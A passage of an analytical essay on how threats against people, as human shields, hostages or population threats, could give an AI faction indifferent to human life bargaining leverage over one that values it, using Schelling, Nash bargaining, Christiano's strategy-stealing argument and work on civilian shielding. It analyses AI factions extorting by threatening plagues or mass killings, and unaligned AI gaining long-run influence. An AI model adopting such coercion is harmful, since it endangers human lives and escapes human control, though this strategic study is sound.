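# Human shields and hostage leverage against AI factions that value human life

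## How concern for human life becomes leverage

Armies have long pressured their enemies by endangering people. They have marched captives ahead of their troops, held hostages to enforce promises, and threatened to burn towns that refused to surrender. The method works only on an enemy who cares whether those people die. AI systems, or groups armed with them, may be able to use it in a conflict where one side cares whether people live and the other does not. Bargaining theory, the history of war, and recent writing about AI all bear on how much of a handicap caring would then be.

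Suppose two sides are at war and each relies on AI to plan and fight. One has put the data centre that runs its AI beneath an inhabited city. The other has a missile that would destroy the data centre but would also kill about fifty thousand people above it. It holds its fire because it does not want to kill them. The data centre's owner gets this protection without buying air defences or making a threat. The protection depends on the other side's concern for human life, since the owner would have fired if their positions were reversed.

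An *AI faction* is one or more AI systems, with any humans they serve or command, acting as one side in a conflict. A *caring faction* is an AI faction that counts human deaths as a loss in themselves. An *indifferent adversary* is an opponent that counts them as a loss only when it has some use for the people, for instance as workers. These terms don't imply that either side is in the right, or that an indifferent adversary is cruel. The difference between indifference and cruelty matters for bargaining. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that two sides who took their greatest delight in each other's pain would have nothing to bargain over and would go on hurting each other. An indifferent adversary doesn't value a city's destruction in itself, so it has a reason to trade the city's safety for something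 it wants.

The target in this example is realistic. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres between 8 and 18 October 2026, three of them belonging to the technology company Yandex. Russia had already struck Ukrainian data centres, some in the middle of Kyiv. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes hits on two office buildings with data centres inside, on 25 and 26 September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026) reports a double strike on a Kyiv data centre the next day that injured three people, two of them children. There is no sign that anyone put data centres in those buildings because of the people around them, and the presence of those people did not prevent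 the attacks.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to hold each other's most dangerous AI projects in check by threatening sabotage and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. They advise building large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. The paper argues that nothing currently defends an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one deep can make construction take three to five times as long and push spending into the several hundreds of billions. An adversary indifferent to civilian deaths could instead use a basement in a crowded district, which would be cheap by comparison.

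### Three forms of leverage

A *human shield* is a person whose presence near a target makes an attacker unwilling to strike it. The shielding side wants only to prevent the strike, and if the strike comes, the attacker does the killing. A *hostage* is a person whom the holder will harm unless the other side meets a demand. In this case the holder does the killing, and the demand can be for anything, such as money, chips, the release of prisoners or a surrender. A *population threat* is a threat to harm very many people whom the threatener does not hold captive, for instance by releasing an engineered plague. It works like hostage-taking, except that there is nobody to guard and no building for rescuers to storm.

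Schelling does not distinguish shields from hostages. He writes that Genghis Khan at first exterminated the people he defeated, but later forced captives to march in front of his army as the first victims of any resistance. He also mentions reports that North Korean and Chinese forces quartered prisoners of war near strategic targets to discourage United Nations bombing. Both cases are shields by the definitions above, but Schelling then calls hostages the purest form of the power to hurt.

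The distinction between shields and hostages matters because different kinds of concern for life are open to different kinds of pressure. A faction whose only rule is never to kill a bystander will not fire through a shield, but it can refuse a kidnapper's demands without breaking that rule, since the kidnapper does the killing. A caring faction, as defined here, counts deaths no matter who causes them, so both methods work on it. The same people can also go from being shields to being hostages. The adversary beneath the city may at first rely on the people overhead as shields, but they become hostages if it later threatens to gas the streets unless its enemy hands over a supercomputer.

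### The parts of a threat

A threat consists of a demand, a harm that follows if the target refuses, a loss to the threatener from inflicting that harm, and some degree of credibility. A threat is *credible* when the target believes the threatener will carry it out if the target refuses the demand.

A threat gives leverage only if the harm depends on what the target does. The target must know what the threatener wants and believe that complying will prevent the harm. Schelling calls this second belief the assurance, and notes that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but leaves him no choice to make. This limits what an adversary indifferent to human life can extract. If a faction that values human life expects the adversary to kill a city's people anyway once it has the upper hand, the threat to them gives the faction no reason to hold fire.

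A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Truck drivers stop for pedestrians who step in front of them, though the pedestrians would be hurt far more in a collision. Schelling uses this example in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, to argue that how much a threat would hurt the threatener need not make a critical difference, provided the other side believes the threat. Branislav Slantchev (2014), in his university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, also rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than the party carrying it out.

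A threat to kill a hostage is harder to believe when the killing would also hurt whoever makes the threat. In the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, which Schelling cites, a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is hidden. His mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat cannot tell them. An adversary indifferent to human life feels no grief or guilt over killing a hostage, but it still loses part of its leverage and whatever other use it had for the person, and it may provoke retaliation. Once the caring faction has refused, killing the hostage gains the adversary nothing directly, and indifference alone does not make it worthwhile, so the faction has some reason to doubt the threat.

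A threatener's reputation can overcome doubts about whether he would carry out his threat. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists walks safely past the London police with explosives in his jacket and a hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that the explosives protect him only because other people believe he would use them.

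An adversary using human shields does not need a reputation of this kind. When Gandhi's followers lay down on railway tracks, only the train driver could still prevent the bloodshed, and Schelling considers a threat fully credible at that point. The people above the data centre never volunteered, but the attacker is in the same position as the driver. The adversary does not have to convince anyone that it would kill the shields, because the attacker's own missile would do that. The remaining uncertainties are whether the people are really there, how many would die, and how much the attacker minds.

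### Deterring and compelling

Threats also differ in whether they are meant to deter someone from starting something or to compel someone to act. Schelling, who coined the word "compellence" for the second kind, thought it was much harder than deterrence because of timing. To deter, one sets the stage and waits. If I park my car across your path, you decide whether to collide. If you threaten to ram me unless I move, you still decide, so you have to get up so much speed that only I can prevent the crash.

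Compelling someone to act also requires a deadline that leaves enough time to comply, but not so much that they don't need to. "Stop where you are" is a clear demand, whereas "go back" leaves open how far. It is also harder to assure the other party that complying will end the demands. A party that has stayed behind a line for a year without being fired on has seen the promise kept every day, but a party told to retreat a mile has only the threatener's word that it won't be told to retreat another.

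A human shield can deter the caring faction indefinitely, and all the faction has to do is keep holding its fire. Hostages and population threats can also deter ("attack us and they die"), but using them to compel is more ambitious and harder to manage. If the adversary orders the caring faction to shut down its own AI by a deadline, someone has to verify the shutdown, and the adversary may then demand the faction's weapons as well. Schelling observed that a threat to throw one large bomb unless somebody moves is not believable until the bomb is thrown, when the damage is already done, so compelling often means applying the punishment gradually until the other side gives in. Hostages make this possible because their holder can kill some of them and keep using the rest to bargain.

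Timing also favours the hostage-taker. Schelling lists "holding prisoners" among activities that are hard to deter once they have begun, because making an opponent stop is closer to compelling than to deterring. Before the capture, the faction that values human life can state what it will not tolerate and wait, but afterwards it must make the first move, set a deadline and say what it will accept.

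### Where the question arose in AI writing

In writing about AI, leverage from concern for human life came up as an exception to a hopeful argument. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), made that argument in "The strategy-stealing assumption" (2019). If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI control the rest, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI has. If every group gains influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, each ends up with as much influence as it has, and humans keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

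Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor and stated the premise it needs, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. The influence must be flexible, because humans do not yet know what they will want to do with it. The premise is called the strategy-stealing assumption, a name that comes from game theory and does not imply actual theft. For example, an aligned AI would look for ways to make money just as an unaligned one would, but it would make the money for humans.

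Christiano thought this plausible enough to treat as a default, and listed eleven ways it could fail. Human fragility is the one closest to the case of the city. An aligned AI wants to keep people alive, and may need them alive to find out what they want. An AI that cares only about making paperclips can therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and its opponents cannot make the same threat in return. Christiano added that the asymmetry may run the other way, since AIs depend on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater or smaller liability than human dependence on ecosystems. A power grid is easier to threaten than a forest, but an AI indifferent to human life needs the grid too.

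As an extreme remedy, Christiano suggested storing people, perhaps in cold storage, and reviving them when the danger has passed. He thought this was workable but almost certainly unnecessary, and acknowledged that most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it. Storage would protect people better against a plague than against a missile, because the site would be a fixed target. Anyone who captured the site would also have hostages who could not escape.

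A related exception arises when an AI takes its values from whatever a certain person wants. An opponent can then try to change what that person wants instead of killing them. The obvious defence is for the person to stop talking to anyone outside tightly controlled conditions. Christiano thought this vulnerability could be worse than physical fragility, because people are fairly willing to hide from a plague but reluctant to cut themselves off from one another.

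Another exception comes from bargaining and need not involve human life. If 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the 1% could threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. If the threat works, their share rises fiftyfold. The majority could make the same threat, but it already has nearly everything, so it would mostly be threatening to destroy its own share. Christiano was unsure how serious this is, though he could imagine it being a big deal. The strength of such a threat depends on what each side would lose if talks failed.

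The fourth exception is that people care about things other than long-run influence. If an unaligned AI puts all of its 1% of resources into shaping the distant future, while humans put in only a tenth of theirs, its 1% competes with 9.9%, and it could end up with roughly 9% of the influence. The same preferences make cold storage and sealed rooms, the defences against the first two exceptions, a greater sacrifice for people than for anyone who cares only about the distant future. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage for the AI that does not change the basic dynamics. That seems right for a slow contest over resources, but in a war a one-time advantage may be enough to win.

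The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the assumption in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025) and concluded that it may well be false in important ways. He distinguishes two problems. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so coordination can in principle help them. When one side's values put it at a competitive disadvantage, the other side doesn't want the problem solved. Threats against people involve both problems. Both sides would prefer that a threatened plague not be released, so they have room to bargain, but the adversary wants to keep the ability to make the threat. Carlsmith mentions the need to protect "frail biological humans" in a single line, as a "unique vulnerability" of good values, and spends far longer on rivals that want only to grow.

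Christiano also remarked that a majority need not match a minority's strategy, because it can simply stop the minority from carrying it out. This is the natural answer to a 1% that threatens the world, but the majority has to find the minority in time and be able to stop it with losses it is willing to accept. A small group can prevent the first by hiding until it strikes. Human shields are meant to prevent the second, as in the opening example, where the caring faction has found the data centre and has the missile but does not fire.

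## What a threat against people does to a bargain

When a threat works, the target gives in and the threatener never has to carry it out, so the damage shows up only in the terms of the settlement. Measuring that damage means comparing the settlement with the one the two sides would have reached without the threat.

The standard model of bargaining with threats comes from John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier account of bargaining to cover threats. It applies to two parties whose interests only partly conflict, who can talk to each other and make enforceable agreements. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes the bargaining in two stages. First, each party declares what it will do if talks fail. Together, these declarations fix the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. The parties then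 choose the arrangement with the largest total payoff and divide the gain over the disagreement point.

The sharing is simple when payoffs are transferable, meaning that the parties can pass something like money between them and a unit is worth as much to one as to the other. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the agreement adds. If S is the total to be divided and dA and dB are the disagreement payoffs, the agreement adds S − dA − dB, so A receives

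dA + (S − dA − dB)/2 = (S + dA − dB)/2

and B receives the rest.

Suppose A, a caring faction, and B, an indifferent adversary, are fighting over 100 units of computing capacity. If they fight on, A can expect to get 40 and B 10, and the war will destroy the other 50. If they make peace and split the 50 saved units equally, A gets 65 and B gets 35.

Now suppose B can kill a large number of people if the talks break down. A would give up 40 units to prevent those deaths, so a breakdown is now worth 0 to A instead of 40. B would lose 4 units by carrying out the killing, perhaps in weapons and workers, which leaves it with 6. A's share of the settlement falls to (100 + 0 − 6)/2 = 47, and B's rises to 53. The threat has moved 18 units from A to B, although nobody has died. Someone who saw only the treaty could not tell this from its nearly even split.

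Suppose instead that the deaths would also lower B's payoff by 40, because B needs those people to run its power stations. A breakdown would then leave B with −30, and A would receive (100 + 0 + 30)/2 = 65, the same as without the threat. The deaths would be as bad for A as in the previous case, but B would gain nothing by threatening them.

| Situation | dA | dB | A receives | B receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
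| No threat against people | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Killing costs A 40 and B 4 | 0 | 6 | 47 | 53 |
| Killing costs A 40 and B 40 | 0 | −30 | 65 | 35 |
| Killing costs A nothing and B 4 | 40 | 6 | 67 | 33 |

B's leverage therefore depends on the difference between the two sides' losses. A's share falls by half that difference, which is (40 − 4)/2 = 18 units when B would lose little by killing the people. If A did not care about the people (last row of the table), B would lose 2 units by making the threat, so it wouldn't make it, and A would keep its 65. On these numbers, A loses 18 units because it cares about them.

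This formula sets no minimum for A's share. If A would give up 134 units to prevent the deaths and B would still lose only 4 by killing, A's share is zero. If A would give up more than 134, A must give B more than the whole prize. The formula also yields the even split in Christiano's example of a 1% that threatens to destroy the world, because both disagreement payoffs drop to zero.

In Nash's model, both sides choose their threats. With transferable payoffs, a player gets a better deal the further ahead of the other it would finish if bargaining broke down, even if both would finish badly. Each side therefore chooses the threat that makes this gap as favourable to itself as possible. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which the available outcomes are symmetrical and neither player can guarantee itself more than zero. But one player has a move that leaves it exactly one point ahead whatever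 the other does, so it gets 2 of the 3 points available and the other gets 1.

Their paper extends the model to many players and shows how the value of being a "spoiler" falls as the cost of spoiling rises. In one case, a regulator who can block the output of a very large number of people holds a position worth about a quarter of that output. If blocking would cost the regulator a fraction c of the lost output, in expected punishment for example, the position's value is multiplied by (1 − c)². When c is one half, the position is worth about 6% of the output instead of 25%. The value falls faster than in the two-player formula because a higher cost both weakens the threat and reduces the number of groupings of players in which the threat is worth making.

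### What the model leaves out

Nash's model assumes that each side must carry out its threat if talks fail. In the example, once talks have failed, B gets 6 if it kills people and 10 if it leaves them alone, so an indifferent adversary would leave them alone. If A knows this and B can't commit to the threat, A can ignore it and hold out for 65. All of B's 18 units therefore come from its ability to commit.

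Later economists tried to relax this assumption. Mao (1993) noted that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary, and built three versions of the model in which players decide whether to commit. With two players, all three gave essentially Nash's result, but with more than two the result depended on the version. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) studied parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter. A faction that values human life and expects a long war therefore has little reason to expect that threats against people will be hard to enforce.

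The model also assumes that each side knows what the other values. A would like B to believe that A cares less about the deaths than it does. If B thought that A would give up only 10 units to prevent them, A would get 62 under the formula instead of 47. But B knows that A has this motive, so it may not believe A even when A is telling the truth, and it might kill a few people to test how much A cares.

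The model also assumes that the parties always reach agreement. They may not, even if both are rational and fully informed. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 65 at the same moment as B binds itself to accept no less than 53 and to kill if refused. The demands total 118, but there are only 100 units. Talks fail, B carries out its threat, and the two sides end up with 0 and 6.

Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested what happens when a threat is available but not binding. They recruited people online and paired them anonymously to split 100 tokens within 60 seconds by exchanging proposals. If the pair failed to agree, each player got a disagreement payoff that both had known from the start. In one version, player B could respond to a failed negotiation by pressing a red button that wiped out A's payoff and cut B's own to 9 tokens.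 In another, B had to arm the button first, and A could see this if B did it during the talks. Each participant played 11 rounds with changing partners, and A didn't learn whether B had pressed the button until the experiment was over, so B couldn't build a reputation by pressing it.

In one of the settings, A would get 60 tokens and B 30 if they failed to agree. Without the button, Nash's formula gives A 65 and B 35. Pressing the button would leave B with 9 tokens and A with 0, so a binding threat to press it would raise B's share to (100 + 9 − 0)/2 = 54.5, a gain of 19.5. If both players care only about their own tokens and B can't commit, the button should make no difference, because B wouldn't swap 30 tokens for 9.

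The results across the settings fit neither prediction. Players facing the button did considerably worse than players in a game without one, especially when their own disagreement payoff was high, but players holding it did not do significantly better. Some holders pressed it, causing heavy losses for both sides. The button also led to more agreements, but mainly when the pair would have had more tokens between them without agreeing. Holders gained detectably only against partners who bargained especially hard, when arming the button could soften their demands.

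The participants were strangers playing for about seven dollars, and if the researchers' explanation is right, B cared at least somewhat about how its payoff compared with A's. An AI faction might be much less impulsive. Still, the results are a reason not to treat B's 53 units as the likely outcome of a real threat. The caring side's loss looks more robust than the threatener's gain, because the caring side will give up something to avoid even a moderate risk.

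Assume that the two sides would certainly agree without a threat, and that B must carry out its threat if A refuses. B then gets 53 if A gives in and 6 if A refuses, compared with a certain 35 if it makes no threat. The threat is worth making for B if the chance that A refuses is below 18/47, or about 38%. At a 10% chance, B can expect 48.3 and A 42.3. Together they lose 9.4 units on average, but B still expects 13.3 more than it would get without the threat.

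### When extortion is feasible

Tobias Baumann, who studies how future conflicts could cause suffering on a very large scale, approaches the problem with rules of thumb. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out everything Bob has, though doing so costs her $500. She demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. Baumann argues that extortion works well only if three conditions hold to a sufficient extent:

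- The threatener can gain a lot compared with what it can lose. Alice can gain $1,000 and lose $500.
- The target can gain little by refusing compared with what it can lose. Bob saves $1,000 if Alice is bluffing, and is $9,000 worse off than if he had paid if she isn't.
- The threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. The button does 20 times as much damage to Bob as to Alice.

The third condition is similar to the lesson of Nash's formula, though Baumann uses a ratio instead of a difference. The first two depend on the size of the demand, and they conflict. According to Nash's formula, Alice should get half the difference between $10,000 and $500, which is $4,750. Asking for that much improves her ratio of gain to loss but gives Bob a better reason to refuse. He should pay $1,000 if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she'll press the button, but $4,750 only if he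 thinks the chance is above 47.5%. An extortionist can therefore still make money from small demands when her victims doubt that she'll carry out the threat.

The same holds for threats against people. An adversary whose threat to destroy a city is doubtful probably can't get its enemy to surrender, but it might get a shipment of chips.

Baumann also points out that the payoffs in extortion have the same structure as those in ordinary trade. In both, the two sides haggle over a price that leaves each better off than if they fail to agree. Telling them apart requires a default, meaning what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, whereas extortion leaves the target worse off. Nash's formula doesn't make this distinction. It treats B's ability to kill people exactly like an ability to walk away and sell to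 someone else, and its "fair" division is fair only in that both sides share equally in the gains from avoiding a breakdown.

### Altruism as a handicap

Economists have argued for decades about whether caring about others leaves a person worse off, mostly using families as their example. Gary Becker argued that an egoist will refrain from hurting an altruist, which can leave the altruist better off than an egoist in the same position. If a father regularly gives his son money, and the son earns $10 by doing something that costs his father $30, the father has less to give, and the son may lose more in gifts than he gained. Collins, in *Altruists and the knowledge problem*, recounts Jack Hirshleifer's objection that this depends on who acts last. A son who has already received all the gifts he will get has no reason to hold back. Collins adds that Becker's argument can also fail if the egoist's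 gain is large enough relative to the altruist's loss.

Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruism often makes people exploitable and leads families to behave in ways that leave every member worse off. An altruist may do something undesirable just to discourage later exploitation. Altruists also have trouble enforcing agreements, because they may be extremely reluctant to punish someone who breaks one.

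Suppose that in the worked example A could use 10 units beforehand to move people out of B's reach. This is worth doing because A ends up with 55 units instead of 47. B is back to 35, and 10 units are wasted on an evacuation that would have been unnecessary if A had been indifferent to those people or B had been unable to threaten them.

Later work showed that the result depends more on the details of the model. Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, modelled one altruist facing several selfish agents. An altruist who acts first can get her best outcome only if a small change in a selfish agent's action affects only his own payoff. An altruist who acts last can get it only if a selfish agent can't manipulate the price of his own payoff, which is roughly how much she must give up to make him better off.

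Not all of this carries over to war. In the family models, the altruist cares about the person who might exploit her, and her generosity gives that person something to lose. A faction that values human life may care mainly about the people in danger, and an adversary that receives nothing from the faction has no gifts to lose. Becker's reason for optimism is therefore weak here unless the two sides also trade with each other. Hirshleifer's worry about the last word applies directly, because an adversary that still holds the weapon after receiving a concession can demand another. Bernheim and Stark's point about punishment applies when punishing the adversary would mean killing people who live under its rule.

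### Losing most of one's resources to extortion

The bleakest version of the argument concerns the very long run. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines whether the future could go very well even if only a minority ends up with the right moral views and acts on them. Their main hope is trade. If most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a minority wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, both groups can have nearly everything they want.

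Threats could spoil such a bargain. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he'll probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right values may be less likely to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

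The arithmetic of the earlier example suggests this is possible. B's threat lowers A's share by 18 units however large the total is, so three adversaries making equally damaging and equally credible threats in turn would take 54 of A's original 65. A could undo B's gain with a threat that, if carried out, would make B lose 40 units and A lose 4, since the formula would then return A to 65. But if the only such threat available to A is to kill people on B's side, A may be unwilling to make it. That unwillingness is a separate handicap from caring about the victims of B's threat, and a faction could have either without the other.

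The argument requires that threats be binding and that targets can't bind themselves to refuse. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help honest trade. The same technology could let an extortionist bind itself to a threat, which would make Nash's assumption more realistic than it is today. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into threats in much depth.

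They also warn about threats that someone carries out. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good things or take fewer resources to produce. If 1% of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way cancels the good done by a hundred units spent well, the harm outweighs any good the other 99% could do. MacAskill writes in his summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that the future could even end up "worse than nothing".

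Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future remains likely even if a small but meaningful share of threats are carried out, provided that there is an upper limit to how good the future can be and that harms subtract from goods without weighing much more than they do. On most of the other moral views they consider, such a future becomes unlikely or uncertain. They conclude that people should try hard to prevent these threats, even at some sacrifice, but they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

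## How human shields restrain an attacker

Human shields can seriously disadvantage an AI faction that values human life, even without any bargaining, because the faction spares targets it could have destroyed. How many it spares depends on how much it minds killing the people around them and on how much the strikes would achieve.

### Forced, willing and merely nearby

Some human shields are volunteers, such as the estimated 100 to 250 peace activists who went to Iraq around the time of the 2003 invasion (Schmitt, *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, 2009). Others are forced to serve. *A Chink in the Armor* (Artz, 2012) cites a United Nations report that Syrian soldiers travelling by bus to raid a village made children stand at the windows so that the children's families and neighbours would not attack.

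Most of the people whom newspapers call human shields have neither volunteered nor been forced. Gordon and Perugini (2021), in *Proximate human shields*, use the term "proximate shields" for people who live too close to a target. They searched major English newspapers from November 2015 to October 2016 for the phrase "human shields", added up the people described, and found seven voluntary shields, 9,456 involuntary ones and 3,354,800 proximate ones. Because they took the highest figure reported for each incident, the totals are a better guide to how journalists used the phrase than to how many people fighters placed as shields. Gordon and Perugini worry about how easily the label spreads, since a spokesman can apply it to a whole city by announcing that the enemy is using the residents as shields, and the attacking army can then blame the enemy for the deaths the army causes.

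The legal definition of using human shields depends on the defender's intent, though an attacker who minds killing civilians faces the same choice whatever that intent is. Vestner (2019) explains in *Addressing the Use of Human Shields* that a defender uses human shields if it mixes its forces with civilians to take advantage of the enemy's duty to spare them. A defender that places its forces carelessly breaks a separate rule on taking precautions. The owner of the data centre beneath the city is therefore shielding in the legal sense if he chose the site because people live above it, even though he never moved anyone. The companies with servers in Kyiv office buildings probably weren't shielding in that sense.

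### How many fighters hide

In the slides *Human shields* (2026), the political scientist Macartan Humphreys models how many fighters will hide among civilians and when this gets the civilians killed. The work is still in progress. Humphreys is revising one of the cases and has not decided whether the model needs an empirical part.

A rebel force first decides what share r of its fighters to hide among civilians. The state then decides how much force s to use in populated areas, from 0 (none) to 1 (all it has). Full force kills a share k of the fighters hidden there, so k measures how well the state's weapons find them. It also kills civilians, and θ is the weight the state gives to those deaths. Fighters who stay in the open die at a rate q whatever happens in the towns. The state's net gain from attacking the towns is therefore

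s × (rk − θ)

which is positive only if r is greater than θ/k. Since the gain grows in proportion to s, the state either holds its fire completely or uses everything. The rebels know this, so they hide as many fighters as they can without going over θ/k.

When θ = 0.3 and k = 0.5, 60% of the fighters hide and the state doesn't attack. A full attack would kill half of those hiding, or 30% of the rebel force, but the civilian deaths would exactly cancel that gain. When θ = 0, the state attacks as soon as anyone hides, so nobody hides. The table adds two more cases and shows what share of their force the rebels lose if q is 0.4.

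| Weight on civilian deaths (θ) | Share of hidden fighters an attack kills (k) | Share who hide | Rebels' losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 40% | 24% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 40% |

No civilian dies in any of these cases. The only disadvantage to the state that cares (second row) is that more enemy fighters survive, since it kills 16% of them where an indifferent state would have killed 40%. Better weapons could close part of that gap, as in the third row. Humphreys finds that their effect on civilians is ambiguous, because fewer fighters hide among civilians but each attack achieves more.

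In the bottom row, the attacker's indifference keeps fighters out of the towns only if the open country is not too dangerous. Civilians don't shield fighters from an indifferent attacker, but a town still provides cover. If q were 0.8, only a fifth of the fighters in the open would survive, compared with half of those in a town under full attack. Rebels who don't care about the civilians would then all hide in the towns, the state would attack, and the civilians would die with them.

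The absence of deaths also depends on the state being equally averse to the civilian harm from each unit of force. Humphreys notes that if the state minds the first deaths little and later ones more, it will use some violence even when everyone has complete information. This may describe a faction that would never destroy a city but would accept a few bystander deaths in a raid.

### Uncertainty, reputation and drawing fire

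In the basic model, civilians die only when someone is unsure how much the state cares about them. Suppose the rebels think there is a three-in-four chance that θ is 0.3 and a one-in-four chance that it is 0.1, with k = 0.5 and q = 0.4 as before. If they hide 20% of their fighters, neither kind of state will attack, and 68% of the force survives. If they hide 60%, then 84% survives if the state is the more humane kind and 54% if it isn't, for an average of 76.5%. Rebels who are indifferent to civilian deaths will therefore hide 60%, which carries a one-in-four chance of an attack on the towns. Rebels who gave those deaths a weight above 0.34 would hide 20% instead.

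Civilians die when rebels overestimate how much the state cares. If the rebels instead underestimate it, believing θ is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, they hide only 20% of their fighters and nobody gets hurt. A caring faction would therefore benefit from an undeserved reputation for ruthlessness, for much the same reason that it would want a hostage-taker to underestimate its concern.

Humphreys also includes a public that watches what the state does. The state gains, and the rebels lose, β times the public's estimate of θ. In the example, that estimate starts at 0.25, the average of the two possibilities, and an attack would lower it to 0.1. If β is 2, the state loses 0.3 in reputation by attacking. The harsher state, with θ = 0.1, gains 0.5r − 0.1 from an attack, so it now attacks only if more than 80% of the fighters are hiding. The rebels can hide 80% without the one-in-four chance of an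 attack, which means the state's concern for its reputation both restrains it and gives its enemy more protection.

Concern for reputation can increase violence overall as well as reduce it. The more fighters hide among civilians, the more an attack would achieve, and the states that care least about civilians may decide to attack and accept the damage to their reputation. Humphreys finds that the most abusive states reveal themselves by attacking, while the moderate ones all hold their fire and so cannot be told apart.

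Rebels may even want the attack, because it would show the public what the state is like. Rebels who know no more about the state than the public does can't expect to gain on average, because a state that holds its fire when provoked looks better for it. Rebels who know that the state is brutal could gain, but if the state cares about its reputation as much as they care about theirs, it has a good reason not to attack. Humphreys finds that deliberately drawing fire helps rebels only if they care more about reputation than the state does, they start out relatively popular, and the public doesn't assume that one side's decency implies the other's cruelty. People used to draw fire are no longer shields in the ordinary sense, because the side that put them there wants the strike to happen.

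### Which targets people can protect

Michael Gross, who writes on military ethics, argues in *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) that shields work only when there are enough civilians around a relatively minor target. Both sides can then see at once that an attack would do disproportionate harm. An army that spares one arms depot can usually find another. Shields can also protect communication sites and mid-level headquarters, but not a missile launcher that is about to fire.

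Humphreys's formula works the same way. If the hidden fighters were worth twice as much to the state, the share that could safely hide would fall from 60% to 30%. If an attack would instead kill twice as many civilians, all the fighters could safely hide.

The data centre in the opening example is hard to protect with human shields, because it runs the enemy's whole war and may have no substitute. An attacker who would leave an arms depot standing to spare fifty thousand people might still kill them to avoid losing the war. The enemy could put the data centre under a bigger city, or spread the computing over many sites so that no single one is worth the deaths. I expect a careful enemy to prefer spreading it out, since each site would then be more like one of Gross's depots.

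Gross argues that guerrillas may use their own people as shields if those people consent, but this creates a paradox. On Gross's account, volunteers take an active part in the war and so become legitimate targets, which makes them useless as shields. People held at gunpoint haven't consented. Gross's solution is to treat shielding like conscription. The war must be just, and the community as a whole must accept the duty. Leaders must spread the danger fairly and protect minors, and they may not punish refusal harshly or use shields to provoke a massacre.

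On these terms, Gross even ranks shielding above ordinary deterrence, which threatens to kill enemy civilians who have not consented. That comparison does little to justify an adversary that puts its servers under a city without the residents' consent. An adversary indifferent to the residents' lives also seems unlikely to meet Gross's other conditions.

### The law as a price

The law of war helps set θ for an attacker who obeys it. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, bars the parties to a conflict from using civilians to protect military targets. The founding statute of the International Criminal Court makes shielding a war crime in wars between states, and the Red Cross considers it illegal in civil wars too. Shielding is a breach even if no attack follows. Vestner cites a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that the ban protects detainees from exposure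 to the risk of harm as well as from the harm itself.

Under Article 51(8), an attacker keeps all its legal obligations to civilians even if the enemy breaks the ban on using them as shields. It must take precautions and respect proportionality, which means that the civilian harm it expects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. An adversary that ignores the ban therefore still benefits from the attacker's compliance with the law. Vestner points out that even a lawful attack can lose the attacker support at home and abroad.

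Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker may count shields' lives for less than other civilians' lives when it weighs proportionality.

The United States' 2015 *Law of War Manual* seemed to allow an attack no matter how many human shields it would kill. Adil Haque, a law professor who writes on the ethics of war, objected in a Just Security post. In his example, ten civilians happen to be walking past one weapons cache, and the enemy has forced twenty others to stand around another. Under the manual, it could be unlawful to strike the first cache and kill ten people but lawful to strike the second and kill twenty.

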